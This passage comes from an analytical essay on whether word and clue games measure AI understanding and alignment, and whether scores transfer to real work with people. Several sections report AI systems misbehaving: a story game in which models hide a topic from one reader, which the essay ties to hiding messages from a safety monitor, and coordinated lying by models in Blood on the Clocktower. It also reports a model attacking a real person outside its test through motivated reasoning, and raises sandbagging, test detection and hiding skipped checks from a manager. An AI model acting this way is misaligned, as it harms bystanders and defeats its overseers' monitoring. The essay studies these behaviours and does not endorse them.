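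Invented concepts would do the most to prevent players from winning with memorized clues. A researcher could tell both players that a "dorvel" is a boat that breaks ice with its tail, and make DORVEL a target. Nobody would have a stock clue for it, although players could still treat it as an odd kind of icebreaker. But the game would then partly test reading comprehension and reveal less about whether an AI and its partner share the meanings of real words.

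### What a player who understood nothing would score

Researchers also need to know how often a team would win by luck alone. In Stephenson and colleagues' single-team Codenames, a guesser who ignored every clue and picked words at random would win about 7% of games. The chance of finding all nine targets before hitting the assassin is 1 in 10, and the team also loses if it picks all eight of the rival team's words, which lowers its chance of winning a little. The language models won most of their games, so luck can't explain their results.

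Luck matters more in Wavelength. If the targets are spread evenly over the multiples of 5, a guesser who ignores the clue and always says 50 will miss by about 26 points on average. Llama 3.2 3B's average error of 21.6 in WavelengthEval is therefore only slightly better.

In one of Beyer and colleagues' games, the guesser has to pick one of three small pictures, so random guessing scores 33. GPT-4 Turbo scored 87 in English and 35 in Telugu. A simple correction puts random guessing at 0 and perfect play at 100:

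corrected score = 100 × (score − chance) / (100 − chance)

This gives about 81 for English and 3 for Telugu. The uncorrected Telugu score of 35 is about what a random guesser would get, so it is little evidence of partial understanding.

A more demanding baseline is a program that only looks up word associations. For RIVER and SWAN, it could search the association norms for a word that people often gave in response to both and rarely in response to the other words on the board. It would have no information about its partner, so an AI that reasons about its partner should do better.

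### Consistent choices that look random

Huynh calculated several baselines exactly in the forced-choice study from September 2026. The study adapts the board game *Deception: Murder in Hong Kong*, in which one player knows the murder weapon and a piece of evidence, and can help the others only by marking options on tiles. The options weren't written with those particular cards in mind. Huynh kept the fixed menu of options but removed the murder story.

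In the grapefruit-and-faucet example, the clue-giver has to choose one of six sizes, from a grain of sand to an aircraft carrier. Each option covers a range of sizes. An object inside the range has a fit of 1, and an object outside it has

fit = exp(−distance from the range / width of the range)

A pair's fit is the fit of its worse-fitting object. Both the grapefruit and the faucet are in the football range, so "about the size of a football" has a fit of 1. "About the size of a chicken egg" has a fit of 0.58, which means the worse-fitting object is just over half a range's width too big.

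A clue's usefulness also depends on how well it fits the other 99 pairs. A simple guesser's belief in the right pair is

*P*(target | clue) = fit to the target / total fit to all 100 pairs

Suppose, using invented totals, that "football" has a total fit of 50 and "chicken egg" has 20. The guesser would give the right pair a 2% chance (1/50) after "football" and a 2.9% chance (0.58/20) after "chicken egg". "Chicken egg" is the more useful clue whenever its total is less than 58% of the total for "football".

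Huynh scored usefulness from 0 for the least useful option on the menu to 1 for the most useful. The main analysis used 125 items where the best description was not the most useful clue. Always giving the best description would score 0.691 on average, and choosing at random would score 0.459. The 21 combinations of language model and scoring rule scored between 0.463 and 0.670.

The random score changed how Huynh interpreted these results. An earlier version of the analysis had emphasised that the models fell outside the range between the best description and the most useful clue. Random choice also falls outside that range, and it falls further outside than 20 of the 21 combinations did.

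To test whether models responded to the objects at all, Huynh showed them each item twice, with the options in a different order, and measured how often the two answers matched. Huynh then subtracted the matches that a model's general preferences would produce, because a model that picks "football" 93% of the time whatever the objects are will give the same answer twice 87% of the time. All 21 combinations still responded to the item, including the 8 whose usefulness looked random and the 5 that described the target worse than random choice would.

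These results are compatible. A model might output "washing machine" whenever the target pair includes something made of metal. Its answers would depend on the objects and be repeatable, but they wouldn't help anyone guess the pair.

A program that only compared word vectors scored 0.640, and one that used only published association norms scored 0.593. Both did better than most of the 21 combinations, so a simple look-up program can compete with these models.

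However, 6 of the 8 near-random results came from two models without extra training to follow instructions. Among the 15 combinations with instruction-trained models, only 2 looked random. One of the 5 poor describers scored 0.389 against 0.399 for random choice, a difference that could easily be noise. The correlation of .30 between responding to the item and distance from random choice is also imprecise. Even if the 21 results were independent, which they aren't, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −.15 to .65.

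The largest models had about 8 billion parameters and couldn't reason before choosing, so the study is weak evidence of how well the leading chatbots of late 2026 would do. The results also come only from the size menu. On the other three menus, which covered whether objects are man-made, whether they can be held and whether they move, the models showed no reliable response to the objects. Huynh is an independent researcher working alone. The planned human data may show that people also score close to random on the harder items, in which case a near-random score wouldn't set these models apart from people.

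## What clue-giving skill says about an AI's intentions

An AI that still gives good clues after researchers have ruled out memory and luck may be working out what its partner will understand. It could use the same ability to keep someone else from understanding. Several games from 2026 reward clues that one listener understands and another doesn't, which makes it easier to see how closely clue-giving skill is related to intentions.

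### Clues that opponents shouldn't understand

ATTUNED, one of the games in *Beneath the Surface*, turns Wavelength into a contest between two teams of two. The clue-giver's teammate and the opponents see the same clue, and each team guesses the target. Only the team with the closer guess can score. It gets 4 points for a guess within 2.5 of the target, 3 within 7.5 and 2 within 12.5. If the closer guess is more than 12.5 away, the opponents get 1 point if it is theirs, but the clue-giver's team gets nothing. The first team to reach 20 points wins.

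A clue that everyone understands is therefore not much use. The researchers gave each team ten short stories that the other team hadn't read, so that players could give clues their teammates would understand better than their opponents. Suppose the scale runs from calming to stressful, the target is 85, and everyone nearly drowns on a boat trip in one of the team's stories. The clue "the boat trip" should lead the teammate to guess about 85, while the opponents may imagine a quiet afternoon on a lake and guess 20.

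Each team consisted of two copies of the same model. Each pair of models played seven games, for 105 in total. The last column, which the researchers call MindRead, is the share of a model's clues after which its own team was closer to the target and within 12.5 points of it.

| Model | Games won | MindRead |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 66% | 34% |
| GPT-5 | 57% | 33% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 54% | 37% |
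| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 51% | 34% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40% | 29% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 30% |

Each model played only 35 games, so GPT-5 mini's three-game lead over GPT-5 could easily be chance. Winning also depends on how well a model guesses from its opponents' clues, so MindRead measures clue-giving better.

The researchers conclude that models communicated selectively about a third of the time. I think that is too generous, because a clue-giver that didn't try to favour its teammate could get the same score. If both teams understand a clue equally well, the clue-giver's team will be closer about half the time, leaving ties aside. If the closer guess falls within 12.5 points in two rounds out of three, the MindRead score would be one third. So these scores don't show that any of the models communicated selectively.

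Visual Allusions, a picture game in the same study modelled on the board game Dixit, provides better evidence. The clue-giver describes one of its cards, the other players each add a card, and those players then vote on which card was the clue-giver's. The clue-giver scores only if some players find the card and others don't. In 100 four-player games among seven models, between 52% and 76% of each model's clues were so obvious that every other player found the card. GPT-5 gave the clue "Too many heads of department" for a card showing a many-headed dragon.

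The researchers then gave two copies of a model the same stories and told each copy that the other had them too. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the share of obvious clues fell by 30% to 50%. Gemini, for example, hinted at a turkey by referring to a story about a Thanksgiving dinner, and only its partner recognised the reference.

This worked less well when the models had to find out for themselves that somebody else knew the stories. GPT-5 referred to them in 93% of its clues when the prompt mentioned the other player's knowledge and in 20% when it didn't. Gemini still referred to them in 83%, but its written reasoning showed awareness that another player knew them only about 5% of the time. It probably used the stories simply because they were in its prompt. No people played any of these games, so we don't know how much better two friends would do. All the models tested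 are well behind the best ones of late 2026.

### Getting a clue past a blocker

Parikh and Ghosal (2026), in *Improvisational Games as a Benchmark for Social Intelligence of AI Agents*, tested GPT-4o on Connections, a party game in which an opponent can block any clue by solving it. (It is unrelated to the *New York Times* puzzle of the same name.)

One player, the setter, picks a secret word and reveals its first letter. A guesser thinks of any word that starts with that letter and gives a clue to it. If another guesser names the word and the setter doesn't, the setter has to reveal the next letter. In Parikh and Ghosal's example, the secret word is "catamaran". The clue "Garfield like?" fails because the setter answers "cat". The clue "Induces a pause in a sentence" works because the other guesser says "comma" and the setter misses it. When the guessers have enough letters, one of them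 gives the clue "Type of boat" for the secret word itself, which the setter can't block.

Parikh and Ghosal calculate how hard a clue should be. Suppose there are *n* guessers, one of whom gives the clue, and every listener has the same independent chance *p* of solving it. The clue then works with probability

(1 − *p*) × [1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹]

The first part is the chance that the setter misses it, and the second is the chance that at least one of the other guessers gets it. The best value is

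*p* = 1 − (1/*n*)^(1/(*n* − 1))

With two guessers, the best clue is one that each guesser solves half the time, and it works 25% of the time. With five, the best clue is harder: each guesser solves it a third of the time, and it works 53% of the time.

A clue-giver can beat these figures by using what they know about the listeners to give one a better chance of guessing the word than another. If the letter is B and the clue is "Sport I played in high school", an old friend may say "badminton" while the setter tries baseball or basketball.

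GPT-4o played all three roles and did much worse than 25%. Across 19 secret words, it gave 1,575 clues before the winning ones, and only 105 (7%) earned a letter. The setter blocked 46%, and the other guesser missed 47%. Some of the misses were nearly blocks. In a sample game with the secret word "xenophobia", both misses happened when the setter and the guesser gave the same answer, such as "xylography" when the clue-giver meant "xylograph". In Codenames, having the same model as a partner helps, but in Connections the opponent was the same model too, so the clue-giver had little difference between partner and opponent to exploit.

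Parikh and Ghosal also gave the players different professions, ages and cultures. GPT-4o used a teammate's background in its clues when the prompt described it, but didn't seem to discover it by trying different kinds of clue. This was an informal observation of one fairly old model, but GPT-5 had similar trouble in Visual Allusions. At least some models therefore seem better at using information about a listener than at finding it out.

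### The same skill in the service of a lie

In another game in *Beneath the Surface*, an AI writes stories about a banned topic, such as democracy, and tries to conceal the topic from one reader (an inquisitor) while letting another (a critic) notice it. GPT-5 did best of the four models, succeeding in 22% of its attempts. It succeeded by writing dull official texts that the inquisitor took for harmless manuals and the critic took for satire.

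A dissident writing under censorship needs this skill, and an AI would need it to hide a message from a safety monitor. The study's ethics statement recognises this problem and supports testing models for the use of subtext, but advises against training them for it.

In *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) had newer models play Blood on the Clocktower, a game of secret teams like Mafia or Werewolf. The evil players know one another, but the good players don't know who is on which side. Every day the players vote on someone to execute, and every night the leader of the evil team, the Demon, secretly kills someone. The good team has to execute the Demon before it runs out of players.

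Patel ran 386 games, with copies of one model on the good team and copies of another on the evil team. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, finished about 430 Elo points above Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. Elo is the rating system used in chess, and a gap of that size means the higher-rated side wins about 92% of the time.

In one game, GPT-6 Astra played the evil team against Claude Opus 5.5. The evil team's Demon pretended to be the Investigator, a good character who learns who the evil players might be. One of its teammates, who could still help the team after dying, privately suggested that the Demon accuse them. The Demon did, and the good players executed the teammate. A good player who could check the identities of executed players later confirmed the accusation. The good players then trusted the Demon more than anyone else, and evil won. The plan worked because the evil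 players had predicted what the others would conclude from true information.

This doesn't show that GPT-6 Astra is dishonest, because Patel put it on the evil team and the rules required it to lie. On the good team, it would have used much the same ability to catch liars. A model that refused to lie would have been bad at playing evil. Similarly, giving a partner excellent clues in Codenames doesn't show that a model is kind. The Clocktower games do show that models can carry out a coordinated deception when assigned one, which makes it more important to know what they would do without such an assignment.

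### The argument that shared concepts come first

Understanding people could still matter a great deal for alignment. In *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (2023), Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues argue that what people value depends on the concepts they use to make sense of a situation, so an AI that ignores those concepts will get their values wrong. For example, someone who isn't aware of a bike lane may stand in it, and a naive observer might conclude that they want a bicycle to hit them.

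Their main example is Alice, who wants a coffee. She much prefers a bakery to a fast-food place, but the bakery is in a courtyard that she can reach only by walking through an unlocked building. If she doesn't realise she can do this, she will go to the fast-food place, and an AI watching her may decide that she prefers fast food.

The usual method for learning goals from behaviour, inverse reinforcement learning, makes this mistake because it assumes that people plan with an accurate picture of their surroundings. Rane and colleagues' method estimates the person's picture as well:

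*P*(*R*, *T* | route) ∝ *P*(route | *R*, *T*) × *P*(*R*, *T*)

Here *R* is what Alice wants and *T* is how she thinks the city works. Suppose an observer sees her take three trips. On one, the bakery is easy to reach and she goes there. On the other two, the bakery is behind the unlocked building and she gets fast food. The observer starts with even odds on which she prefers, and assumes that people choose the place they prefer 95% of the time when they think they can reach both. If the observer also assumes that Alice knows about the building, they will put the chance that she prefers the bakery at only 5%, but if they start with even odds on whether she knows, they will put it at 91%.

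Rane and colleagues found the same pattern in three simulated mazes. When the walker didn't know about the shortcuts, the usual method gave wrong answers with high confidence, while their method gave the right ones. They also showed the routes to 100 people, whose judgments were much closer to the results of the researchers' method.

Alice seems to lack a fact rather than a concept, since she presumably knows what an unlocked building is. *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) has an example that fits the word "concept" better. Young children think that a tall, thin glass holds more juice than a short, wide one, even after watching someone pour the same amount into each. A child and an adult may both want to share the juice fairly and still disagree about who has more.

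On this view, word games test something that value alignment depends on. If people and an AI rate the same things very differently on a scale from unfair to fair, it won't help much that both favour fairness.

*Concept Alignment* also gives a reason for caution about the results of such games. In a thought experiment it borrows from the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, a linguist hears someone say "gavagai" while pointing towards a rabbit. The word could mean "rabbit", but it could also mean "undetached rabbit part", and nothing the linguist observes will rule that out. Rane and colleagues conclude that using language correctly doesn't prove that two speakers share concepts.

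Two players could win every round with "gavagai" while meaning different things by it. In practice, such differences matter if they eventually affect behaviour. Rane and colleagues mention an image classifier that had learned to associate the label "wolf" with a snowy background. Its labels would match people's until it was shown a wolf indoors. A game that uses only typical examples could miss a difference like this, so a high score is better evidence of shared concepts if the items include many unusual cases.

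### What the Alignment League Benchmark measures

The research company Softmax makes a more direct claim in *The Alignment League Benchmark*, which presents its games as a test of an AI agent's capability to align with people and with other AIs. In the first game, Cogs vs Clips, AI agents run a colony on an asteroid, where they have to gather resources and fend off a swarm of hostile machines. They communicate without words, only by moving around and displaying symbols such as a heart, so they need to work out what their teammates are trying to do and make their own plans easy to read.

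The whole team gets one score, so Softmax puts agents into randomly chosen teams and looks for agents whose teams do better than expected, much as psychologists separate one person's contribution from a partner's. It is looking for what it calls "organic alignment", in which agents align without a hierarchy, through shared understanding and mutual adaptation.

By that definition, the benchmark's name is reasonable. An agent that makes many different teams do better can adapt to others, which is close to collaborative alignment. Softmax also claims to measure only a capability. Its founder, Emmett Shear, treats whether a system can align and whether it does as separate problems, according to TBPN Digest's summary of an interview with him, *Twitch co-founder Emmett Shear's new AI safety startup Softmax* (2025). Reporting the result as an "alignment score" can easily obscure this distinction.

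In Cogs vs Clips, the agents' goal is fixed in advance. Softmax plans to add human players and games in which agents have to develop shared goals and values themselves. Those games would be more relevant to intent, especially if researchers also checked whether an agent keeps helping its team after it stops being rewarded for the team's score.

### Knowing what people want and doing it

The same is true of the word games. In ATTUNED, for instance, the clue-giver is prompted to help its own team get close to the target and keep the opponents further away. *Beneath the Surface* lists this as a limitation and suggests studying whether models use subtext without being told to. As in Codenames, an AI with quite different aims would probably play the same way.

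Adding a temptation, such as a private bonus for misleading the partner, would not fix this if the rules announced the bonus, because taking it would just be another way of playing the game, like lying in Blood on the Clocktower. A better test would look like ordinary work. For example, someone could ask an AI to summarise a project for a manager when an honest summary would reveal that the AI had skipped some checks. The AI would need to predict what the manager will understand, as in a clue game, but it could also gain from a misunderstanding.

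An AI can identify an action as harmful and still take it. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack a real person who had nothing to do with the test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the situation in a simulation, adding more and more evidence that the target was real. When asked about it separately, the model increasingly answered that an attack would harm a real person and wasn't part of the task, but the extra evidence didn't lower the attack rate. When the researchers also added an explicit note not to attack, the model attacked in only 3 of 25 runs.

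AISI (2026) defines alignment as whether a model reliably acts as intended, "including respecting the limits it has been given". Mythos 5 could often identify those limits, which would have counted in its favor on a test consisting only of questions.

While attacking, Mythos 5 often argued that its target was only a simulated part of the exercise, and in many runs its reasoning didn't mention possible harm to real people. This could have been a failure of understanding, if the model never applied what it knew. Järviniemi and colleagues instead suspect motivated reasoning, because its bad arguments all supported the conclusion that would let it continue its task, and it made more of them than less capable Anthropic models did. They admit that their evidence about the causes is indirect.

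A cooperative word game would be unlikely to reveal this problem. The AI gets more points the more accurately it judges what its partner will think, so the accurate conclusion is also the convenient one. In the replayed incident, by contrast, accepting that the target was real would have meant giving up an approach to the task.

The investigation also shows why it matters whether a model can detect that it is being tested. Most of Anthropic's newer models attacked far less often than Mythos 5, but they were also more likely to suspect an alignment test, so Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of the improvement is due to better alignment. Any word game used to test intent would have the same problem, because a Codenames board with a scoring rule is obviously a game or a test.

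The experiments were all about cybersecurity, and nobody compared the models' attack rates with their skill at clue games. So they don't show that the two are unrelated. They do show that a model can give the right answer about people's interests and still act against them, and several other models from Anthropic and OpenAI had a similar gap. (How large it was depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the target was real, the gap was clear in just three models.)

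### If understanding is necessary but not sufficient

An AI can try to do what people want without understanding them well. The office assistant that deleted the old drafts may have meant well. But Rane and colleagues' argument limits this, because an AI without the concept of volume can't aim to give everyone the same amount of juice. An AI needs some shared meaning with people even to try to do what they want, and more to succeed.

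If so, a high score should raise our confidence in an AI's alignment at least slightly. Suppose 60 of 100 AI systems understand people well enough, and 45 of those also try to do what people want. A randomly chosen system has a 45% chance of being aligned, but one that passes a perfect test of understanding has a 75% chance. If 98 of the 100 understand people well enough and the same 45 are aligned, passing the test raises the chance only from 45% to 46%. For everyday words, the leading models of late 2026 are probably closer to the second case, so another high score should add little to our confidence.

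A low score can be more informative than a high one, especially on concepts that matter. Suppose that people place "reading a partner's private messages" at 80 on a scale from harmless to harmful, and an AI places it at 30. If the AI gives similar answers for other invasions of privacy, its developers should worry about letting it manage anyone's phone, even if it is trying to help. They would first have to rule out more ordinary explanations, such as a confusing prompt or an unusual group of human players. An AI could also lose on purpose if it had a reason to appear less capable, so even a very low score wouldn't prove that it doesn't understand.

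In games with an opponent, a low score may be a good sign. GPT-5's dragon clue lost it points because everybody understood it, and people who monitor what AI systems write to each other might prefer models that struggle to write clues only their partner understands.

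## Whether game results carry over to real work with people

A word game could be useful even if it revealed nothing about an AI's intentions. If people also work well with the systems that do well in the game, a company could choose an assistant by its game score, just as the employer in Cronbach and Meehl's example could choose workers by a test with blocks. But the company would need evidence that game scores predict how well people work with an assistant, and so far there is very little.

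### An image game in which people gained nothing

An early warning came from GuessWhich, a game in which an AI clue-giver sees a secret photograph. The guesser sees only a one-sentence description, asks nine questions about the photograph, and then picks photographs from a pool until they find the right one. Chattopadhyay, Yadav and colleagues (2017) used the game in *Evaluating Visual Conversational Agents via Cooperative Human-AI Games* to test whether training that had helped two AIs play together would also help people playing with an AI.

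The two AIs first learned to imitate human conversations about photographs. Das and colleagues then had them practise with each other and rewarded exchanges that helped the guesser. The secret photograph rose from roughly 1,000th place in the guesser's ranking to roughly 500th, out of about 10,000.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues replaced the AI guesser with people. The human players completed 280 games with the clue-giver that had only imitated people and 280 with the one that had also practised. The table shows the average number of guesses, so lower is better.

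| Guesser | Clue-giver that only imitated people | Clue-giver that also practised |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 6.9 | 7.2 |
| AI that only imitated people | 5.6 | 5.3 |
| AI that also practised | 4.7 | 4.7 |

People did slightly worse with the practised clue-giver, but the difference could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.44). They rated the two versions about equally on accuracy, fluency and four other qualities. Chattopadhyay and colleagues conclude that progress when AIs play each other doesn't seem to predict progress when they play with people.

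The table suggests a narrower explanation. Most of the gain from practice came from the AI guesser, the player that people replaced. With the same AI guesser, switching to the practised clue-giver saved 0.3 guesses at most, so there was hardly any improvement for people to benefit from. The experiment was also too small to detect a gain of that size. Within its margins of error, the practised clue-giver could have been anywhere from about 0.4 guesses better with people to 1.1 worse.

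GuessWhich shows that a pair's score can rise without both players improving. It gives weaker evidence that a real improvement in one AI disappears when its partner is human. Chattopadhyay and colleagues suggest future work pairing the practised guesser with human clue-givers, which would test this second claim better.

### What practice at Codenames improves

Researchers can also use training to test whether a game exercises a skill that is useful elsewhere. If it does, a model trained on the game should improve at other tasks. Comparing one model before and after this training is better controlled than comparing different models, because the model's size and original training data stay the same.

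*Playing with Words, Improving with Rewards* describes such an experiment with three small open models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family. The researchers simplified Codenames by removing the assassin and the neutral words, which left two to six targets and two to six wrong words on each board. On most boards, the targets came from one topic, such as the ocean, and the wrong words from another. Each model practised both giving clues and guessing, on 3,680 examples in total.

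When the model gave a clue, Gemini 2.5 Flash guessed from it. The reward was

targets found / all targets − wrong words picked / all wrong words − picks not on the board / all picks

Suppose the board has four targets and three wrong words, and Gemini picks three targets and one wrong word. The reward is then 3/4 − 1/3, or about 0.42, while a perfect set of guesses earns 1. The same formula applied to the model's own guesses. A response that broke the format rules, such as a clue already on the board, earned −1.

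The researchers then tested the models on ten sets of creativity tasks and four sets of mathematics and science questions. These are some of the results, in percent, before and after training:

| Task | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a word that links three others | 5.5 → 5.9 | 11.4 → 12.6 | 34.3 → 35.1 |
| Solve a *New York Times* Connections puzzle | 11.5 → 11.7 | 29.9 → 27.6 | 50.8 → 47.2 |
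| Match a caption to a cartoon | 40.6 → 43.3 | 53.6 → 53.9 | 57.1 → 59.6 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 43.3 → 56.7 | 66.7 → 70.0 | 80.0 → 66.7 |
| Graduate-level science questions | 41.4 → 47.0 | 52.5 → 54.6 | 61.1 → 59.1 |

The largest model improved on 20 of 23 creativity measures, mostly by small amounts. The smallest model improved on all four sets of mathematics and science questions. The AIME has only 30 problems, so a change of 13 percentage points is four problems, which makes the large changes in mathematics less impressive.

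Training also narrowed the smaller models' vocabulary. When the researchers asked the models for many lists of words that were as unrelated as possible, the share of distinct words fell from 20% to 10% for the smallest model and rose from 26% to 28% for the largest.

Connections is probably the task here most like Codenames, since players have to find what links several words, yet two of the three models got worse at it after training. The researchers attribute the largest model's decline to longer reasoning, during which it more often broke the rule that each word belongs to one group (17 times, compared with 7 before training). With reasoning turned off, it solved 27.3% of the puzzles both before and after training, so the practice doesn't seem to have damaged or improved its ability to see links between words.

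The most relevant test of shared-meaning alignment compared the models' ratings of how strongly words relate to various concepts with people's average ratings. It produced nine correlations, one for each of three models on each of three kinds of concept. After the models practiced Codenames, five correlations rose and four fell, none by more than 0.03. On this test, at least, practice brought the models hardly any closer to people's judgments about words.

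It is also unclear whether training on Codenames caused the gains that did occur, because the study had no comparison model trained in the same way on something else, such as logic puzzles. The researchers acknowledge that the training method or the practice at step-by-step reasoning could explain part of the effect. No people guessed from the trained models' clues, so we don't know whether the models became better partners for people even at Codenames.

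### Shorter names outside the game

Training on conventions has come a little closer to ordinary use. Hua, Wang and Artzi (2025), in *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation*, took examples from 2,000 television scripts of characters mentioning something at length and later referring to it more briefly. They trained two open models, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, to prefer the long version for a first mention and the short version for a later one. The preference for a long first mention was meant to stop the models from using a short name before anyone could know what it referred to.

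The first test was a reference game with words instead of pictures. The clue-giver had to describe one of four everyday objects without naming it, such as "the flat, rectangular thing with the handle that you sweep into" for a dustpan. Each object came up six times, and GPT-4o mini was the guesser. After training, Gemma's descriptions shrank by 26% over the game, from 42 characters to 31, and Llama's by 14%. Without the training, neither model became more efficient. The trained models were slightly less accurate than the untrained ones at first, but nearly as accurate by the end.

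People still did much better, finishing at about 17 characters. But Hua and colleagues calculated that figure after removing 35.5% of the human players, whose wording kept changing in the later rounds. They believe, plausibly, that these players had misread the instructions. But by removing them, they selected the human players partly by the behaviour they wanted to measure, so the published average exaggerates how reliably people form conventions.

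The second test used conversations in which an assistant with access to an official document answers questions about social security, veterans' affairs, motor vehicles or public health. Each model completed one of the assistant's replies at a point where the reply had to mention something again. GPT-4o then judged whether the trained or the original model referred to it more concisely. In 481 cases, the trained Gemma model was more concise than the original 121 times and less concise 45 times, and nearly all the rest were ties. For Llama, the figures were 135 and 46.

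This is real transfer, because the models had practised neither the game nor this kind of conversation. But every test case came from a point where the human assistant had shortened the name by at least two words, so a model could do well just by being brief. If a user has asked about two applications, "the form" may be too short, but this test wouldn't penalise it. No user read the replies, so the results show that the models' wording changed, but not that it was easier or faster to understand.

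Vaduguru and colleagues showed that training a model for success and brevity helped human guessers, but only in the kind of game the model had practised. None of the training experiments shows that practice at a word game helps an AI work with people on a different task.

### When an AI's knowledge doesn't reach the user

Studies of chatbots with real users show how large the difference between a test and joint work can be. The most striking is a randomised study of medical advice by Bean, Payne and colleagues, in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, which *Nature Medicine* published in February 2026. (It is separate from the review of benchmarks by Bean, Kearns and colleagues.)

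The study had 1,298 participants in the United Kingdom and used ten scenarios written by doctors. In one, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. Participants chose what to do, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions they had considered. Three groups used chatbots, one based on GPT-4o, one on Llama 3 and one on Command R+. A control group used whatever they normally would, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge. Each group gave 600 responses.

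| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model named a relevant condition when given the whole scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentioned one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |

Participants who used a chatbot named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases, whichever of the three models they used. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high. The chatbot users were also no better than the control group at choosing what to do. Across all groups, 43% of the choices were right.

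Information was lost in both directions between participants and models. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out something the model needed. When the models mentioned a relevant condition, they usually mentioned others too. They suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7% were correct, which is hardly better than choosing from the models' suggestions at random.

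These failures have counterparts in word games. A participant who leaves out a symptom is like a clue-giver whose clue fits too many words, and a chatbot that lists the right condition among several wrong ones also gives its partner a poor clue. A good word game might therefore detect some of these problems. The study didn't include a word game, but it did check two other substitutes for real users.

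The first substitute was a set of 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions. The models' accuracy on them was largely unrelated to how well people did with the models. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while its users scored below 20%. The second substitute was a language model playing the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did. Their scores on the ten scenarios didn't predict people's scores for naming conditions and only weakly predicted people's choices of what to do.

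Much like the model judge in Wavelength, which made clues look better than they were for people, the simulated patients made the models look more helpful than they were with real users. However, both checks compare scenarios within each model. They show that exam questions don't identify the scenarios in which users will struggle, but three models are far too few to tell whether a model with a better exam score helps its users more. The models date from 2024, and the participants were playing a role rather than worrying about their own health.

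### Exam questions as conversations

*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) compared an AI's results alone and with users on the same 396 multiple-choice questions. The questions covered mathematics, physics and moral judgement and came from a popular exam-style benchmark. The 650 participants in the main study answered some questions by themselves and others with help from either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B.

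Participants in the ChatBench study did better with the AI's help. When they answered first by themselves and then consulted the AI, they corrected 54% of their wrong answers and changed only 10% of their right answers to wrong ones. One reason the medical study had a different result may be that its control group could search the internet, while ChatBench participants working alone weren't supposed to use other tools. ChatBench participants were also given four possible answers, which makes it easier to recognise a good suggestion.

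The AI's accuracy when working alone was still a poor guide to users' accuracy with its help. Across questions, the correlation between the two was about .45. Chang and colleagues calculate that it would have been about .9 if users' answers had simply followed the AI's. Working alone, GPT-4o was 25 percentage points more accurate than Llama, but its users were only five to nine points more accurate than Llama's, depending on whether they had first attempted the question on their own.

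This is partly because people don't phrase their questions the way a test does. In only 34% of conversations did the user ask nearly the original question, receive an answer and accept it. Chang and colleagues also looked at more than 300 cases where GPT-4o always answered the question correctly by itself but the user got it wrong. In 64% of them, GPT-4o had given the user a wrong answer or no clear answer, often because the user had asked a related but different question or left out a crucial number.

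Training a simulated user on these conversations raised its correlation with real users' accuracy on new questions from .41 to .63 for GPT-4o and from .39 to .65 for Llama. But Llama's accuracy alone had a correlation of .61 with its users' accuracy on the same questions, so the simulation added little for Llama.

### The user's share of the result

The ChatBench data also show that some people get more out of an AI than others. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) reanalysed 11,008 answers by 667 participants. After accounting for question difficulty and each person's ability, they estimate that GPT-4o raised accuracy by 24 percentage points and Llama by 16. Their 2025 estimates were 29 and 23 points. Both sets of estimates use ChatBench's data, so neither independently confirms its results.

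Llama's result shows that a partner can help people even when it knows less than they do. By itself, Llama answered only 39% of the questions correctly, compared with 55.5% for people. Riedl and Weidmann also found that people improved on questions the AI couldn't solve alone, which they take as evidence of synergy rather than copying. But copying could still play a part. When ChatBench users succeeded on questions that the AI nearly always got wrong by itself, the AI had given them the right answer in almost half the conversations. Those users deserve credit for apparently asking in a way that worked better than the original question, but they may then have copied the answer.

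Skill at working alone and skill at working with an AI were different but related. The correlation between them was .34 in the full data and .64 among people who had answered twice as many questions alone, whose solo skill could be estimated more precisely. Weidmann and Deming had earlier found that good human teammates stand out for social intelligence rather than IQ. To look for something similar in work with AI, Riedl and Weidmann had language models rate users' messages for signs that the writer was considering what the AI knew and needed to know. People with higher ratings did better with the AI. The ratings were less strongly related to how well people did alone, and that relationship could be due to chance.

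This resembles the skill that word games are supposed to test, but it is the user's skill rather than the AI's. The ratings also come from the same messages that the AI answered, so they may partly reflect clear writing. Riedl and Weidmann acknowledge that they can't establish cause and effect. A word game could measure the skill separately. Researchers could have people give clues to other people and then work with an AI, to check whether the better clue-givers benefited more from the AI and whether a vocabulary test would have predicted this just as well.

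### Holding general ability constant

A similar test for AI systems has to account for general ability, because stronger models tend to be better at almost everything. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026) reduced this problem by scoring each model as a teammate only on tasks it had first solved alone with all the facts. They tested 19 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on 240 team tasks based on material such as accident reports, clinical cases and programming problems.

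In the team version, models scored 20 to 47 points lower with a scripted teammate who caused trouble than with one who behaved well. The troublesome teammate might, for example, hold the decisive fact without realising that it mattered. General capability predicted much of the result, but models with nearly the same capability differed by up to 11 points. This suggests that a good test could measure something about teamwork beyond general ability. However, every teammate was a language model rather than a person, so the test has the same gap as self-play in Codenames.

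For a word game, researchers could instead use a partial correlation, which estimates how closely two scores are related among systems of equal general ability:

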